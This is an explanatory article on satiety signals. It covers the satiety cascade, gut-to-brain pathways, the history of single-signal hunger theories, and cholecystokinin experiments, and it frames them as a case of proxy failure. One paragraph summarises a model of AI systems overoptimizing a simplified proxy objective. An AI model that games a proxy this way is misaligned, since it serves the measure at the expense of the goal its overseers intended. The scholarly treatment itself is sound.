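# Redundant satiety signals and protection against proxy failure

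## What satiety signals stand in for, and how a proxy fails

Satiety signals are the sensations, nerve impulses and hormones that reduce eating. They arise in the mouth, stomach, intestine and fat tissue, and the brain combines them to end a meal and delay the next. Each signal measures the energy a meal will supply only indirectly, through something that usually goes along with it, such as the taste of the food, the stretch of the stomach wall, the arrival of fat or protein in the gut, or the level of a hormone in the blood.

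The body relies on such stand-ins because absorption is slow. A person can finish a meal in a quarter of an hour, but digesting and absorbing it takes several hours. The gap is wider for liquids, which people consume faster. *Appetite control* (Blundell, de Graaf and colleagues, 2010), a report on how to test claims about filling foods, gives times of about 17 minutes for eating 500 grams of apples and a minute and a half for drinking the equivalent amount of juice. If people ate until their bodies had absorbed enough, each meal would last for hours, so the brain has to end the meal based on a forecast of what the body will absorb.

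### Meal size and meal number

Satiation, as Blundell and colleagues define it, is the process that ends a meal, and it therefore sets the meal's size. Satiety is the inhibition of eating after the meal, which sets the time until the next one. Usage varies: *Ultra-Processed Food, Reward System and Childhood Obesity*, a review, applies "satiety" to the ending of a meal as well. The two are worth keeping apart because a day's intake is a product:

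daily intake = average meal size × number of meals

Suppose someone eats four meals of 500 kcal a day, or 2,000 kcal in total, and a drug that strengthens satiation shrinks each meal to 400 kcal. If the person still eats four meals, daily intake falls by one fifth, to 1,600 kcal. But if hunger returns sooner after the smaller meals and the person eats five, intake is 2,000 kcal again. Measuring intake at a single lunch would not distinguish these outcomes.

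*Bang-Bang Control of Feeding*, a study of meal timing, reports that animals change both the duration and the frequency of their meals after food deprivation or forced feeding, in a way that regulates overall intake. The evidence in people is less clear. Blundell and colleagues report no strong relationship between how often people eat and what they weigh. They suggest that meal size may therefore be the key to overeating in obesity, but add that researchers still debate the roles of meals and snacks.

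### The satiety cascade

The usual model of these processes is the satiety cascade, which Blundell proposed about two decades before the 2010 report. It orders them by time. Sensory effects come with the first mouthfuls. Cognitive effects are expectations about how filling a food will be. Post-ingestive effects arise from food in the stomach and intestine, and post-absorptive effects begin once nutrients pass through the intestinal wall into the blood. *The Control of Food Intake in Humans* (2022), a chapter of the online textbook Endotext, also distinguishes episodic signals, which rise and fall with each meal, from tonic signals, which come from the body's tissues and energy stores and shift appetite slowly.

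The table sorts the signals by the place where they arise.

| Layer | What it measures | Timescale | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory (mouth and nose) | Taste, smell and texture, and how long and how intensely they last | Seconds to minutes, during the meal | Energy that does not show in taste or texture |
| Stomach | Stretch of the stomach wall, and so the volume of the meal | Minutes, until the stomach empties | How much energy that volume holds |
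| Intestine | Nutrients touching the gut lining, which releases hormones in response | Minutes to hours, as the stomach empties | Food still in the stomach, and the size of the fat stores |
| Body fat | Leptin and insulin, hormones whose levels rise with body fat | Days to months | The size of the meal in progress |

The stomach and the intestine respond to a meal in sequence. *Gastrointestinal Sensing of Meal-Related Signals in Humans, and Dysregulations in Eating-Related Disorders* (Hajishafiee, Bitarafan and Feinle-Bisset, 2019) reports that food first stretches the stomach, and that as the stomach empties, nutrients increasingly meet receptors on hormone-releasing cells in the gut, with fat and protein the most potent triggers. This sequence explains the gaps in the last column. Half a litre of water fills the stomach as much as half a litre of cream. The intestine can distinguish the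 two, but only after the stomach has let some through, and a fast eater may have finished by then.

Expectation has no row in the table because it has no sensor. People learn what to expect from a food by linking its taste and look to what followed when they ate it before. In one study that Blundell and colleagues cite, people ate 70 to 80 grams of savoury cheese biscuits but about five times that weight of pears in light syrup, although they liked the two about equally. The biscuits held 2,268 kJ per 100 grams and the pears 272 kJ, so people got roughly 1,700 kJ from the biscuits and 1,000 kJ from the pears. The larger helpings of pears only partly made up for their lower energy density (energy per gram). Experience may have set those portions, but volume may have too, and the two foods differ in many other ways. A cleaner test is to change a food's energy density secretly while matching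 the taste. When experimenters do this, people are slow to change how much they eat.

The forecast also depends on when people expect to eat next. In an experiment by de Graaf and colleagues, people ate more of a test meal when they knew they would have no food for the next two hours than when the next meal was 20 minutes away. Often, though, a meal ends because the food is finished rather than because of a signal from the body. A field study of US soldiers, covering about 5,700 main meals and 8,800 snacks, found that they ate the whole portion in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. Satiety signals can still affect how much people eat in such cases, through what they have learned to put on the plate.

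### From the gut to the brain

Stretch and chemical receptors in the gut wall signal the brain mainly through the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the organs of the chest and abdomen. The nerve's sensory fibres, the vagal afferents, end in the nucleus of the solitary tract (NTS). *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* describes the NTS as the place where sensory information from the internal organs first enters the central nervous system. Taste fibres from the mouth also end there. From the NTS, the signals travel to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger.

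Cholecystokinin (CCK), for example, is a hormone that intestinal cells release in response to fat and protein. According to *The Control of Food Intake in Humans*, CCK activates receptors near the outlet of the stomach, vagal afferents carry the signal to the NTS, and the hypothalamus combines it with other signals.

Leptin and insulin travel in the blood to the hypothalamus, where they inhibit neurons that promote eating and excite neurons that suppress it, according to *Peptide Hormones in Appetite Regulation*. The same review reports that CCK and two other gut hormones, GLP-1 and PYY, act on the hypothalamus both directly and by relay through the brainstem. The layers therefore have separate sensors but share some neural pathways, so cutting the vagus nerve interrupts both stretch and nutrient signals.

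### Proxy failure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone or something uses in place of a goal. Once a proxy becomes a target, it stops being a good measure of the goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this proxy failure, and economists know it as Goodhart's law. The dead rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for every rat tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the money. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats, and the rat population surged.

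The account has four terms. A regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback. The goal is the state that the regulator tends to bring about. Agents are the people or things the feedback acts on, and the proxy is the agents' output that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the regulator was the government, the goal was a smaller rat population, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the rat tails. Neither regulator nor agent needs a mind. In evolution, peahens regulate peacocks by choosing mates, and the peacock's tail is the proxy.

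John and colleagues name two conditions that create pressure towards failure. The proxy must affect the agents through reward or selection, and the system must be complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that do not serve the goal, such as rat farming. When both conditions hold, even a blind search will eventually find these easier ways. Failure is not inevitable, because a regulator that is itself under selection may lose out if its proxy drifts too far from the goal, just as a company goes bankrupt when its sales targets ruin its profits.

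John and colleagues give three reasons for using a proxy, and each applies to the end of a meal. First, the goal may not be observable in time, as when nutrients are absorbed too slowly to show an eater when to stop. Second, no regulator can account for every future condition, and taste receptors could not have evolved to suit every later food. Third, choosing between options requires a single ranking, so the eater's many signals have to be combined into one decision about whether to take the next mouthful.

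John and colleagues include diet in their list of examples. The goal is nutrition and health, the proxy is the reward from sweet and salty tastes, and the agents are the brain's representations of foods, which compete for influence over behaviour. These rewards encourage eating, but the same terms also fit satiety signals, which discourage it. The regulator is the brain circuits that start and stop meals, the goal is an energy intake that matches the body's needs, and the proxy is the combined satiety signal. The agents are foods and the learned preferences for them. People eat more of a food that tastes good and produces little satiation per kilojoule. If they also buy it again, manufacturers have a reason to make similar foods. John and colleagues make a related suggestion, that fast-food companies profit from disrupted signalling between gut and brain.

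Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal it is judged against. The sweetener aspartame binds to the sweet-taste receptor and is about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugar, so sweetness no longer tracks energy. This is a failure if the receptor's function is to find sugar, but it is what a dieter wants. Whether overeating is a failure also depends on the goal. *The Control of Food Intake in Humans* explains that compensation is stronger for an energy deficit than for a surplus. Some researchers think that eating beyond immediate need was adaptive when food was scarce and uncertain. Weight gained at a feast is therefore a success if the goal is to survive a famine, but a failure if the goal is a stable weight or long-term health.

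The harm also depends on what the proxy omits and on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of overoptimization in AI systems with simplified objectives. Suppose the true value of two good things, x and y, is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible point has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, maximizing it drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, worth 4. Each entry in the last column of the table of satiety layers is like y, a quantity that one signal omits. The harm from omitting it depends on how much foods can vary in that quantity and on whether another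 layer measures it.

That suggests using several proxies with different gaps as a defence. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) make a broader case in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary published with John and colleagues' article. They argue that a diverse and changing population of proxies keeps the damage small. Their example from the brain is the hypothalamus, where separate circuits serve feeding, drinking and mating. Each of these goals is a partial stand-in for evolutionary fitness, and together they approximate it better when balanced than when one takes over, as in addiction.

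The argument rests on analogies across many fields and does not fully transfer to satiety. Hunger and thirst are different goals that compete, whereas stomach stretch and gut hormones bear on the same goal, so it takes a further argument to show that several measures of one thing protect each other. One of the commentary's examples suggests what that argument would need. Groups solve problems better when members first work alone and then combine their answers, while too much communication makes them alike and worsens the result. This suggests that diversity helps as long as the members do not all make the same mistake. However, John and colleagues point out that every proxy a regulator adds also gives agents something new to exploit.

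### Lost signals and misleading signals

A satiety signal is lost when its sensor or pathway stops working, for example because the cells that make the hormone have died or a surgeon has cut the nerve. It is misleading when the sensor and pathway work normally but the signal no longer tracks the energy eaten. Aspartame, for example, activates a healthy sweet receptor and its nerve without the energy that usually comes with sweetness.

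The closest published distinction to this one is between open and closed failure. *Proxy failures in practice* (Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues, 2024), another of the commentaries, pointed out that a proxy can be poor from the start, with no feedback loop making it worse. In reply, John and colleagues separated open failure, where the cause lies outside the optimization, from closed failure, where optimizing the proxy degrades it. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still help under open failure, but tends to make things worse under closed failure. Satiety signals can mislead in either way. A new sweetener that happens to produce a misleading taste signal is an open failure, while a food supply that drifts over decades towards whatever people keep eating would be a closed one. A cut nerve is closer to an open failure, although it leaves no signal to rely on.

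Redundancy, the presence of several components able to do the same job, handles a lost signal differently from a misleading one. Suppose, for illustration, that the mouth, stomach and intestine each yield an estimate of a 600 kcal meal and the brain takes the average. If one channel is lost and the brain leaves it out, the other two still give 600. But the brain may not leave it out, because a silent stretch nerve looks the same to it as an empty stomach. If it counts the lost channel as zero, the average falls to 400 and the eater keeps eating. If one channel misleads and gives 300, the average is 500, and the disagreement between channels is at least a clue to the error. But if a food lowers all three estimates to 400, the average is also 400, and comparing the channels can't reveal the error because they all agree.

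## The search for one hunger signal, 1912 to the 1960s

For about half a century, physiologists tried to explain eating with a single signal. They proposed contractions of the empty stomach, glucose use, body temperature and the size of fat stores. A signal is sufficient for stopping a meal if it can stop one by itself, and necessary if meals do not end normally without it. The same tests apply to starting a meal, which the earliest of these theories were meant to explain.

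### Stomach contractions

In *An explanation of hunger*, Cannon and Washburn (1912) traced hunger to stomach contractions. Washburn swallowed a balloon connected to a device that recorded the contractions, and he pressed a key whenever he felt hungry. Macmillan's textbook summary, *Cannon and Washburn’s Classic Hunger Study*, reports that the contractions accompanied the feelings of hunger. The theory that followed held that contractions start a meal and food ends it by stopping them, so no separate satiation signal is needed. Kissileff, in *John Brobeck, and the Hypothalamic Control of Eating (I)*, notes that other possible ways of stopping a meal received little attention.

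Matching records cannot show which event causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Removing the stomach is a stricter test. Live Science's *What Causes Hunger Pangs?*, a popular account, reports that hunger persists without contractions and even without a stomach. Contractions are therefore not necessary for hunger, though they may well cause the pangs people feel before lunch. Smith and Gibbs (2014), in *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation*, recall that support for the theory was dwindling by 1972.

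### Diluted food

In 1947 Edward Adolph mixed rats' food with kaolin, a clay, or with cellulose, which added bulk but almost no energy. The later study *Choice of diets of differing caloric density by normal and hyperphagic rats* reports that the rats ate proportionately more, which kept their energy intake constant. If a fraction d of the diet is filler, a rat needs 1/(1 − d) times its usual amount of food to get the same energy, or a quarter more when one fifth is filler and twice as much when half is. Adolph also gave rats their food and water together as milk. *The central nervous control of food and water intake* reports that energy content alone determined how much they drank, even though they took in excess fluid.

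The usual inference was that rats eat for energy. The result counts against volume as the only signal that ends a meal, because the rats made up the missing energy even when filler made volume a misleading guide to it. Taste was not essential to this adjustment, since Epstein and Teitelbaum found in 1962 that rats adjusted to dilution even when the food went straight into the stomach.

Rats could not fully correct for heavily diluted food. *Influence of Level of Energy Demand on the Ability of Rats* describes an experiment in which rats ate a commercial diet containing up to 70 per cent perlite, a mineral filler, for 12 days. Mature rats maintained their energy intake up to about 45 per cent dilution, and weanlings up to about 40 per cent. To do so, a rat has to eat about 1.8 times its usual weight of food at 45 per cent dilution, and would have to eat 3.3 times at 70 per cent.

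Dilution also tests only one direction of error. Filler lowers the energy in a full stomach, so the risk is eating too little. Food with more energy per gram than usual creates the opposite risk, and Adolph's results in rats give little evidence of how well an animal would correct for it. A constant energy intake doesn't identify the signal that keeps it constant, either.

### Feeding and satiety centres in the brain

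Research on the brain's role began with patients. In 1901 Alfred Fröhlich described obesity and infertility in people with tumours near the pituitary gland, and physicians disagreed about whether the gland or the brain above it was responsible. In *Hypothalamic lesions and adiposity in the rat*, Hetherington and Ranson (1940) used an instrument to guide an electrode into the lower middle hypothalamus and destroyed part of it, leaving the pituitary intact. López and Friedman (2026), in *Hypothalamic regulation of energy homeostasis*, recount that the rats became obese and developed the same hormonal problems as Fröhlich's patients.

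John Brobeck, then a medical student at Yale, repeated the operation as practice for a study of diabetic rats. When he mentioned that his rats were getting fat, his supervisor asked what they were eating. According to Kissileff, Brobeck and colleagues found in 1943 that rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, the area near the midline, usually began to overeat before they had fully recovered from surgery. Restricting their food prevented the weight gain in most of them, which showed that overeating was the main cause. Once the rats were very fat, the overeating subsided.

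Bal Anand joined Brobeck in 1951 and tried to replicate the result, but his rats stopped eating and died. Moran (2014), in *Bal Anand and John Brobeck and the Hypothalamic Control of Eating (II)*, explains that a faulty instrument had passed too much current and destroyed a larger area than Anand intended. He and Brobeck then made smaller lesions in different places. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus, which is further from the midline, abolished eating when it was on both sides of the brain but had no effect when it was on only one. When they combined the two operations, rats that were overeating after ventromedial damage stopped eating at once when they lost the lateral area, but ventromedial damage did not restore eating in rats that had already lost it.

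Anand and Brobeck inferred that the lateral area is a feeding centre, constantly active unless the ventromedial area inhibits it. Many researchers came to regard the ventromedial area as a satiety centre. If satiety signals ended meals by acting there, rats whose ventromedial area had been destroyed should not respond to those signals. Kissileff reports that these rats respond normally to liquid that stretches the stomach, nutrients in the gut and infusions of hormones that reduce eating. He concludes that destroying the area instead removes the effect of a slow, long-acting signal.

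The lateral lesions were harder to interpret, because the current also destroys fibres passing through the area, and the loss of those fibres could have reduced eating. Anand and Brobeck had evidence against this explanation, because lesions just in front of or behind the critical area reduced eating for only a day or two. Work on dopamine fibres around 1970 nevertheless shifted attention to the passing fibres. Researchers then used toxins that kill local cells but spare these fibres, and confirmed that the lateral area itself contributes to eating.

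Both areas are therefore still regarded as parts of a wider network. The clearest evidence against a single centre comes from rats whose brainstem has no connection to the forebrain, which includes the hypothalamus. Grill and Kaplan (2002) report that these rats respond to taste and to inhibitory signals from the gut much as intact rats do but, unlike intact rats, do not eat more after going without food. The gut can therefore reduce the size of a meal without the hypothalamus, though adjusting intake after a fast seems to need the forebrain.

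### Glucose

Even if the hypothalamus did control eating, it would need information about the body's energy. In 1953 Jean Mayer proposed that the information came from glucose, on which the brain depends almost entirely for energy. His glucostatic theory held that certain hypothalamic cells respond to the rate at which they use glucose. He did not think that the concentration of glucose in the blood was the signal. To estimate glucose use in people, he and his colleagues compared blood from a fingertip, which is close to arterial blood, with blood from a vein at the elbow:

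estimated glucose use = fingertip glucose − vein glucose

A larger difference suggests that the tissues between the two points have taken up more glucose. Levin (2013) reports in *Mayer and the Glucostatic Hypothesis* that people usually felt less hungry when the difference was larger. Mayer inferred that low glucose use starts eating and high glucose use ends it.

Glucose uptake in the arm is an indirect measure of what happens inside brain cells. Gerard Smith and Alan Epstein ran a more direct test with 2-deoxyglucose, which reduces cells' use of glucose while raising its concentration in the blood. *Smith and Glucoprivic Feeding* (Smith, 2013) recounts that rats and monkeys ate more after receiving it. A sharp fall in glucose use is therefore sufficient to start eating, but it is not necessary, because rats that had recovered from lateral hypothalamic damage controlled their food intake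 normally even though they no longer responded to an acute fall in the brain's glucose use.

Smith, James Gibbs and colleagues then asked whether a fall in glucose use starts ordinary meals. In 1972 they reported that the smallest dose of 2-deoxyglucose that increased eating was about four times the smallest dose that raised blood glucose. If falling glucose use started ordinary meals, blood glucose should therefore rise before each one, but no one had observed such a rise in any mammal. Later experiments in rats found that the two thresholds overlapped, which makes the fourfold difference less certain. However, Smith adds that no one has found conditions in which eating has the clearly lower threshold that Mayer's theory requires.

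Levin reaches a similar conclusion from later work on glucokinase, an enzyme that some neurons use to sense glucose. Changing its activity in the ventromedial hypothalamus altered how rats counteracted low blood glucose but had no significant effect on their normal eating or weight. In people, a fall in blood glucose increases hunger only as an emergency response, at levels low enough to impair thinking and alertness.

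Smith and Gibbs reasoned that if a fall in glucose use does not start ordinary meals, a rise does not end them. That does not strictly follow, since a signal could end meals without starting them. However, Mobbs, Isoda and colleagues (2005), in *Impaired glucose signaling as a cause of obesity and the metabolic syndrome*, describe the claim that rising blood glucose ends a meal as difficult to prove.

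### Body fat

Gordon Kennedy was more interested in stability over weeks. In *The role of depot fat in the hypothalamic control of food intake*, Kennedy (1953) observed that young rats eat more when they lose more heat or produce milk, and match intake to need so closely that their fat stores stay almost constant. He proposed that the hypothalamus detects substances released from fat tissue and adjusts eating to keep fat stores steady, a process he called lipostasis.

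The main alternatives were Mayer's theory and Brobeck's proposal that cold encourages eating and the warmth produced by digesting a meal inhibits it. Kennedy tested Brobeck's idea with small groups of rats, including four with ventromedial damage. If the damage had destroyed temperature sensors, a hot room should have had less effect on their eating. Levitsky (2016), in *Gordon C. Kennedy and the Lipostatic Control of Eating*, reports that the lesioned rats cut their intake as much as intact rats did. Kennedy also restricted the lesioned rats' food until they returned to their weight before surgery. When he let them eat freely again, they overate again at both normal and high temperatures.

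In another test, Kennedy fed two lesioned rats and one intact littermate a diet that was half kaolin. The lesioned rats ate less and lost weight, while the intact rat changed little. Back on normal food, the lesioned rats doubled their intake and regained the weight. Kennedy took this as support for the idea that rats regulate their fat. The regained weight fits that idea, but the weight loss fits it less well, because a rat defending a higher level of fat should have eaten more of the diluted food. Kennedy had also found earlier that older, fatter rats sharply reduced their intake of a kaolin diet, so Adolph's finding does not hold for every rat.

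Fat stores also change too slowly to end a meal. A person with 15 kg of body fat stores roughly 135,000 kcal, so a 600 kcal meal equals less than half a per cent of the store. In 1955 Mayer accepted Kennedy's hypothesis as an explanation of long-term regulation but still held that glucose controlled individual meals. The fat-store explanation of long-term regulation has held up better than the glucose explanation of meals.

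Even stable fat stores do not prove that the body has a target for them. *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony* (Geary, 2018) discusses a 1977 paper in which Wirtshafter and Davis used a thought experiment to compare set points with settling points. A settling point is a weight at which energy intake and expenditure happen to balance, without any stored target. If tastier food raises intake, weight rises until expenditure catches up, and then stays there.

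### Hervey's joined rats

Kennedy had proposed a signal from fat but had not shown that it travels in the blood. During his doctoral research, Romaine Hervey tested whether it does by using parabiosis, an operation that joins two animals so that they share a blood supply. In *The effects of lesions in the hypothalamus in parabiotic rats*, Hervey (1959) damaged the ventromedial hypothalamus of one rat in each of several pairs. According to Harris, in *Douglas Coleman’s Parabiosis Studies in Obese and Diabetic Mice*, the lesioned rat overate and became obese, while its partner appeared to eat less, lost weight and had far less fat.

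Hervey inferred that the fat rat produced a circulating signal but could no longer respond to it. The signal crossed to the other rat, whose intact hypothalamus responded as if that rat were too fat. Hervey's experiment was much stronger evidence for a fat signal than Kennedy's feeding experiments. In 1994, Jeffrey Friedman's group identified leptin, a hormone that could be this signal.

The design could detect only slow signals. Harris reports that joined rats exchange their total blood volume about ten times a day. In ten minutes, roughly the length of a rat's meal, only about 7 per cent of that volume would cross, so a hormone that ends a meal and then breaks down quickly could go undetected.

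Later experiments also raised doubts about whether the signal acts mainly on appetite. *Specific depletion of body fat in parabiotic partners of tube-fed obese rats* (Harris and Martin, 1984) describes 15 pairs in which one rat was tube-fed twice its normal intake. After 46 days the partners had a normal lean mass but very little fat, although they had eaten about 90 per cent as much as rats in pairs that ate freely. Because they ate only slightly less, something in the blood probably also changed how they stored or used fat.

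### What still had to explain the end of a meal

None of this explained why a rat stops eating within about ten minutes. Tasting and swallowing food are not enough to end a meal normally. Pavlov, and later Janowitz and Grossman in 1949, studied dogs with an opening in the oesophagus, so that the food they swallowed never reached the stomach. The dogs ate prolonged meals (Gibbs, Young and Smith, 1973, *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas*). That left stretch of the stomach wall as the main candidate, but Smith and Gibbs doubted that something as important as ending a meal depended on stretch alone.

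These negative results did not show that the rejected signals had no role, however. If any of several signals can end a meal, an animal that loses one of them will still stop eating. Researchers could therefore remove each signal in turn and find none of them necessary, even though the animal would overeat if it lost them all. No one had shown a single signal to be both necessary and sufficient for stopping a meal, but this was consistent either with several signals contributing or with one undiscovered signal being responsible.

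## Cholecystokinin and nutrient sensing in the intestine, from 1973

In 1972 Gibbs and Smith began to search the gut hormones for a signal that ends a meal. There was already some evidence that the blood of a fed animal carries a signal to stop eating. *Peptides and the Control of Meal Size* (Woods, West and colleagues, 1981) describes an experiment in which Davis and colleagues mixed the blood of a rat that had just eaten with that of a rat that had not. The unfed rat then ate a considerably smaller meal than usual. Mixing the blood of two hungry rats did not have this effect, so the procedure itself did not cause the smaller meal.

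Smith and Gibbs recall that hormones suited the problem because food touching the lining of the stomach and intestine releases several of them before eating stops. They began with CCK, a hormone already known to make the gallbladder contract and the pancreas release digestive enzymes.

### The first injections

Gibbs, Young and Smith (1973) reported experiments on 120 rats in *Cholecystokinin decreases food intake in rats*. They injected partially purified cholecystokinin (CCK) into the abdomens of fasted rats shortly before offering food. The rats ate less, whether the food was solid or liquid, and larger doses had larger effects. Because the partially purified extract contained other substances, they repeated the test with CCK-8, a synthetic copy of the hormone's last eight amino acids, and got the same result. Secretin, another gut hormone, did not affect eating. Thirsty rats drank normally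 after a dose of CCK that reduced eating, which suggests that the hormone had not made them too weak or drowsy to swallow.

*Cholecystokinin-decreased food intake in rhesus monkeys* reports the same effect in five monkeys that received CCK into a vein just before a meal. The lowest dose cut their intake by 26 per cent. A second experiment used the amino acid phenylalanine to make the monkeys release their own CCK. The L form of phenylalanine strongly stimulates CCK release, while its mirror image, the D form, has only a weak effect. Smith and Gibbs report that monkeys ate less for three hours after receiving the L form in the stomach, but not after the same volume of the D form, so volume can't explain the difference. CCK is the most likely explanation, although the body also uses the two forms differently after absorbing them.

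### Sham feeding

Injecting CCK can show that it is able to reduce a meal, but not that it normally does. Smith and Gibbs reasoned that if food in the intestine ends a meal partly by releasing CCK, keeping food out of the intestine should make the meal larger. They fitted rats with a gastric fistula, a tube from the stomach through the abdominal wall. When the tube is open, liquid food drains out as the rat eats. In this procedure, called sham feeding, the rat tastes and swallows normally, but its stomach does not fill and no food reaches the intestine. After 17 hours without food, rats with the tube open kept eating throughout a two-hour test.

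Draining the stomach removes stretch and all the other intestinal hormones as well as CCK, so this result did not identify CCK as the signal. The experimenters therefore restored signals one at a time. In one experiment they infused liquid food into the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, while the rat was sham feeding, and in another they injected CCK beforehand. Both treatments ended the sham feeding, and the rats then groomed and rested, as they usually do after a meal.

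CCK slows the emptying of the stomach, and *The Role of the Autonomic Nervous System in the Pathophysiology of Obesity* notes that some researchers consider this the main way it reduces eating, because food stays in the stomach longer and keeps it stretched. Experiments on intact rats could not rule this out, but CCK also reduced eating in sham-fed rats, whose stomachs were draining, so slower emptying cannot be the whole explanation. A signal from the intestine can therefore be enough to stop eating, at least when the experimenter supplies enough of it.

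Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, fitted each of four monkeys with one tube in the stomach and one in the duodenum. With both tubes closed, the monkeys took 85 per cent of their total intake in the first ten minutes of a 40-minute test, then groomed and appeared to sleep. With the stomach tube open, they started eating at the same speed but hardly paused, and ate 2.9 times as much in total.

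When only the duodenal tube was open, about a third of what the monkeys swallowed stayed in the stomach, but they still ate more than normal. Food therefore had to accumulate in the intestine to keep the meal to a normal size, which requires food to arrive there before the meal is over. To check this, the experimenters added barium to the food of two monkeys and took X-rays at the moment they stopped eating. The food had already spread well along the duodenum. It was a liquid, however, and a solid meal would leave the stomach more slowly. According to Iba, Kitano and Iwasaki (2025), in *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding*, up to 40 per cent of a meal may have passed beyond the duodenum by the time a person feels full.

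### From the intestinal lining to the brainstem

The signal begins in enteroendocrine cells, which release hormones and are scattered through the lining of the gut. Those that make CCK are mostly in the upper small intestine, and they respond to fat only after it has been digested. Lieverse, Jansen and colleagues (1994), in *Effect of a low dose of intraduodenal fat on satiety in humans*, cite experiments in which oleic acid, a fatty acid, released CCK and reduced eating when it entered the duodenum of rats, while triolein, the intact fat from which digestion frees oleic acid, did neither.

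The cells release CCK into the surrounding tissue, where vagal afferents end. Some of it enters the blood, but the review *Obesity in the Otsuka Long Evans Tokushima Fatty Rat* describes the main route as local, from the cell to nearby nerve endings. There CCK binds to the CCK1 receptor, which older papers call type A. The binding activates the nerve fibre and makes it more sensitive to the volume of the stomach and intestine. The fibres then carry the signal to the NTS.

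Researchers tested this account by cutting the nerve. Smith, Jerome and colleagues (1981), in *Abdominal vagotomy blocks the satiety effect of cholecystokinin in the rat*, found that cutting the vagus in the abdomen, or only its branches to the stomach, abolished or reduced the effect of injected CCK. Woods and colleagues found a smaller loss of effect. A dose that reduced the meals of intact rats by 40 per cent reduced those of operated rats by about 20 per cent. But the operated rats drank only about 5 ml of liquid food in a normal test, compared with 25 ml for intact rats, so a reduction was difficult to measure. These experiments show that the vagus carries much of the effect of injected CCK, but not whether it carries all of it.

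### The dispute over fast contacts

Hormones carry signals slowly. *Enteroendocrine cell regulation of the gut-brain axis* reports that some hypothalamic neurons responded less than 30 seconds after nutrients entered the gut, but took minutes to respond to infused CCK. CCK could still be the early signal, since an infused hormone has further to travel than one released beside a nerve ending, but the difference in timing encouraged researchers to look for a faster route.

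*From Epithelial Sensing to Visceral Pain* recounts evidence, reported by Kaelberer and colleagues in 2018, that some enteroendocrine cells, known as neuropod cells, signal to vagal neurons much as neurons signal to each other. The cells form synapse-like contacts with the nerve and release glutamate, a neurotransmitter that acts within milliseconds.

*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* describes a later test in mice bred so that light of one colour switched off the CCK-labelled cells of the duodenum. Sugar in the gut normally activated the vagus, but this response disappeared when the light silenced the cells. Almost none of the vagal neurons isolated in a dish responded to sugar. The nerve therefore depends on the gut cells to detect sugar, whether or not a synapse joins them.

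Synaptic contacts between enteroendocrine cells and vagal fibres are harder to confirm anatomically. *Identification of vagal afferent nerve endings in the mouse colon* reports that labelling vagal fibres from their cell bodies outwards did not confirm any. It also criticizes the original evidence, which came partly from cells grown together in a dish, where sensory neurons can sprout towards cells that they might never touch in the body. This objection is limited because the colon is far from the duodenum, where fat and protein first release CCK. Iba and colleagues accept that the contacts exist but call them relatively infrequent. In mice, most vagal endings lie near the cells that make GLP-1 and PYY without forming a synapse with them. *Microbial metabolites as modulators of gut–brain communication in neurodegeneration* describes direct confirmation of the contacts in the human intestine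 as limited.

It is also uncertain how much the fast signal contributes to ending meals. Iba and colleagues explain that glucose entering neuropod cells makes them release glutamate, which strengthens the animal's preference for sugar and encourages further eating. Researchers call this effect appetition, in contrast to satiation. Fat has a similar effect. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that, of more than 1,800 vagal neurons recorded in mice, about 8 per cent responded to both fat and sugar and another 8 per cent responded only to fat. CCK was involved in carrying these signals, which helped to teach the mice to prefer fat. The CCK released by a fatty meal can therefore help to end the meal and also strengthen the animal's preference for fat.

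### Nausea as a rival explanation

An animal that feels sick eats less, so a drug can look like a satiety signal when it is only making the animal ill. The usual test relies on rats avoiding a flavour they tasted shortly before becoming sick. The experimenter offers a new flavour, gives the drug and later offers the flavour again. Gibbs, Young and Smith found no aversion to the flavour after CCK, and their rats did not appear ill.

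Other laboratories disagreed. Woods and colleagues list three reports in which CCK caused no aversion and two in which it did. They add that the test can be too sensitive, since even a small infusion of salt solution produces an aversion in some conditions. Gibbs and Smith therefore relied partly on behaviour after the meal. Rats that stopped eating after CCK groomed and became drowsy, as rats do after eating their fill. Drinking was another check, but CCK reduced water intake in some experiments and not in others.

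Woods and colleagues doubted that any such control could settle the question. Injecting a synthetic hormone into the abdomen is unnatural, but a very large meal can also make an animal feel somewhat ill, so slight nausea would not prove that CCK has no normal role. They wanted experiments that blocked the action of an animal's own CCK. If injected CCK reduces eating only because the dose is large enough to cause sickness, then blocking the CCK released during a meal should not change how much the animal eats.

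Later work in mice suggests why the two explanations were so hard to separate. Iba and colleagues describe one group of NTS neurons that causes aversion through its connections to the pons, a region just above the NTS, and another that reduces eating without aversion. A large dose of a gut hormone might activate both groups, while an ordinary meal might act mainly through the second, but this is still conjecture.

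### Blocking the receptor

Moran, Ameglio and colleagues (1993), in *Blockade of type A, but not type B, CCK receptors postpones satiety*, gave rhesus monkeys devazepide, a drug that blocks the CCK1 receptor, half an hour before a daily four-hour feeding period. The monkeys pulled a lever for one-gram food pellets, and a computer recorded every pellet. The lowest dose that raised intake was 32 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The effect peaked at 100 micrograms per kilogram, when the monkeys ate 47 per cent more over the four hours.

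Most of the change came from a larger and longer first meal. The monkeys also waited longer before their next meal, but the wait did not grow in proportion to what they had eaten. Moran and colleagues measured this with the satiety ratio:

satiety ratio = time until the next meal ÷ size of the first meal

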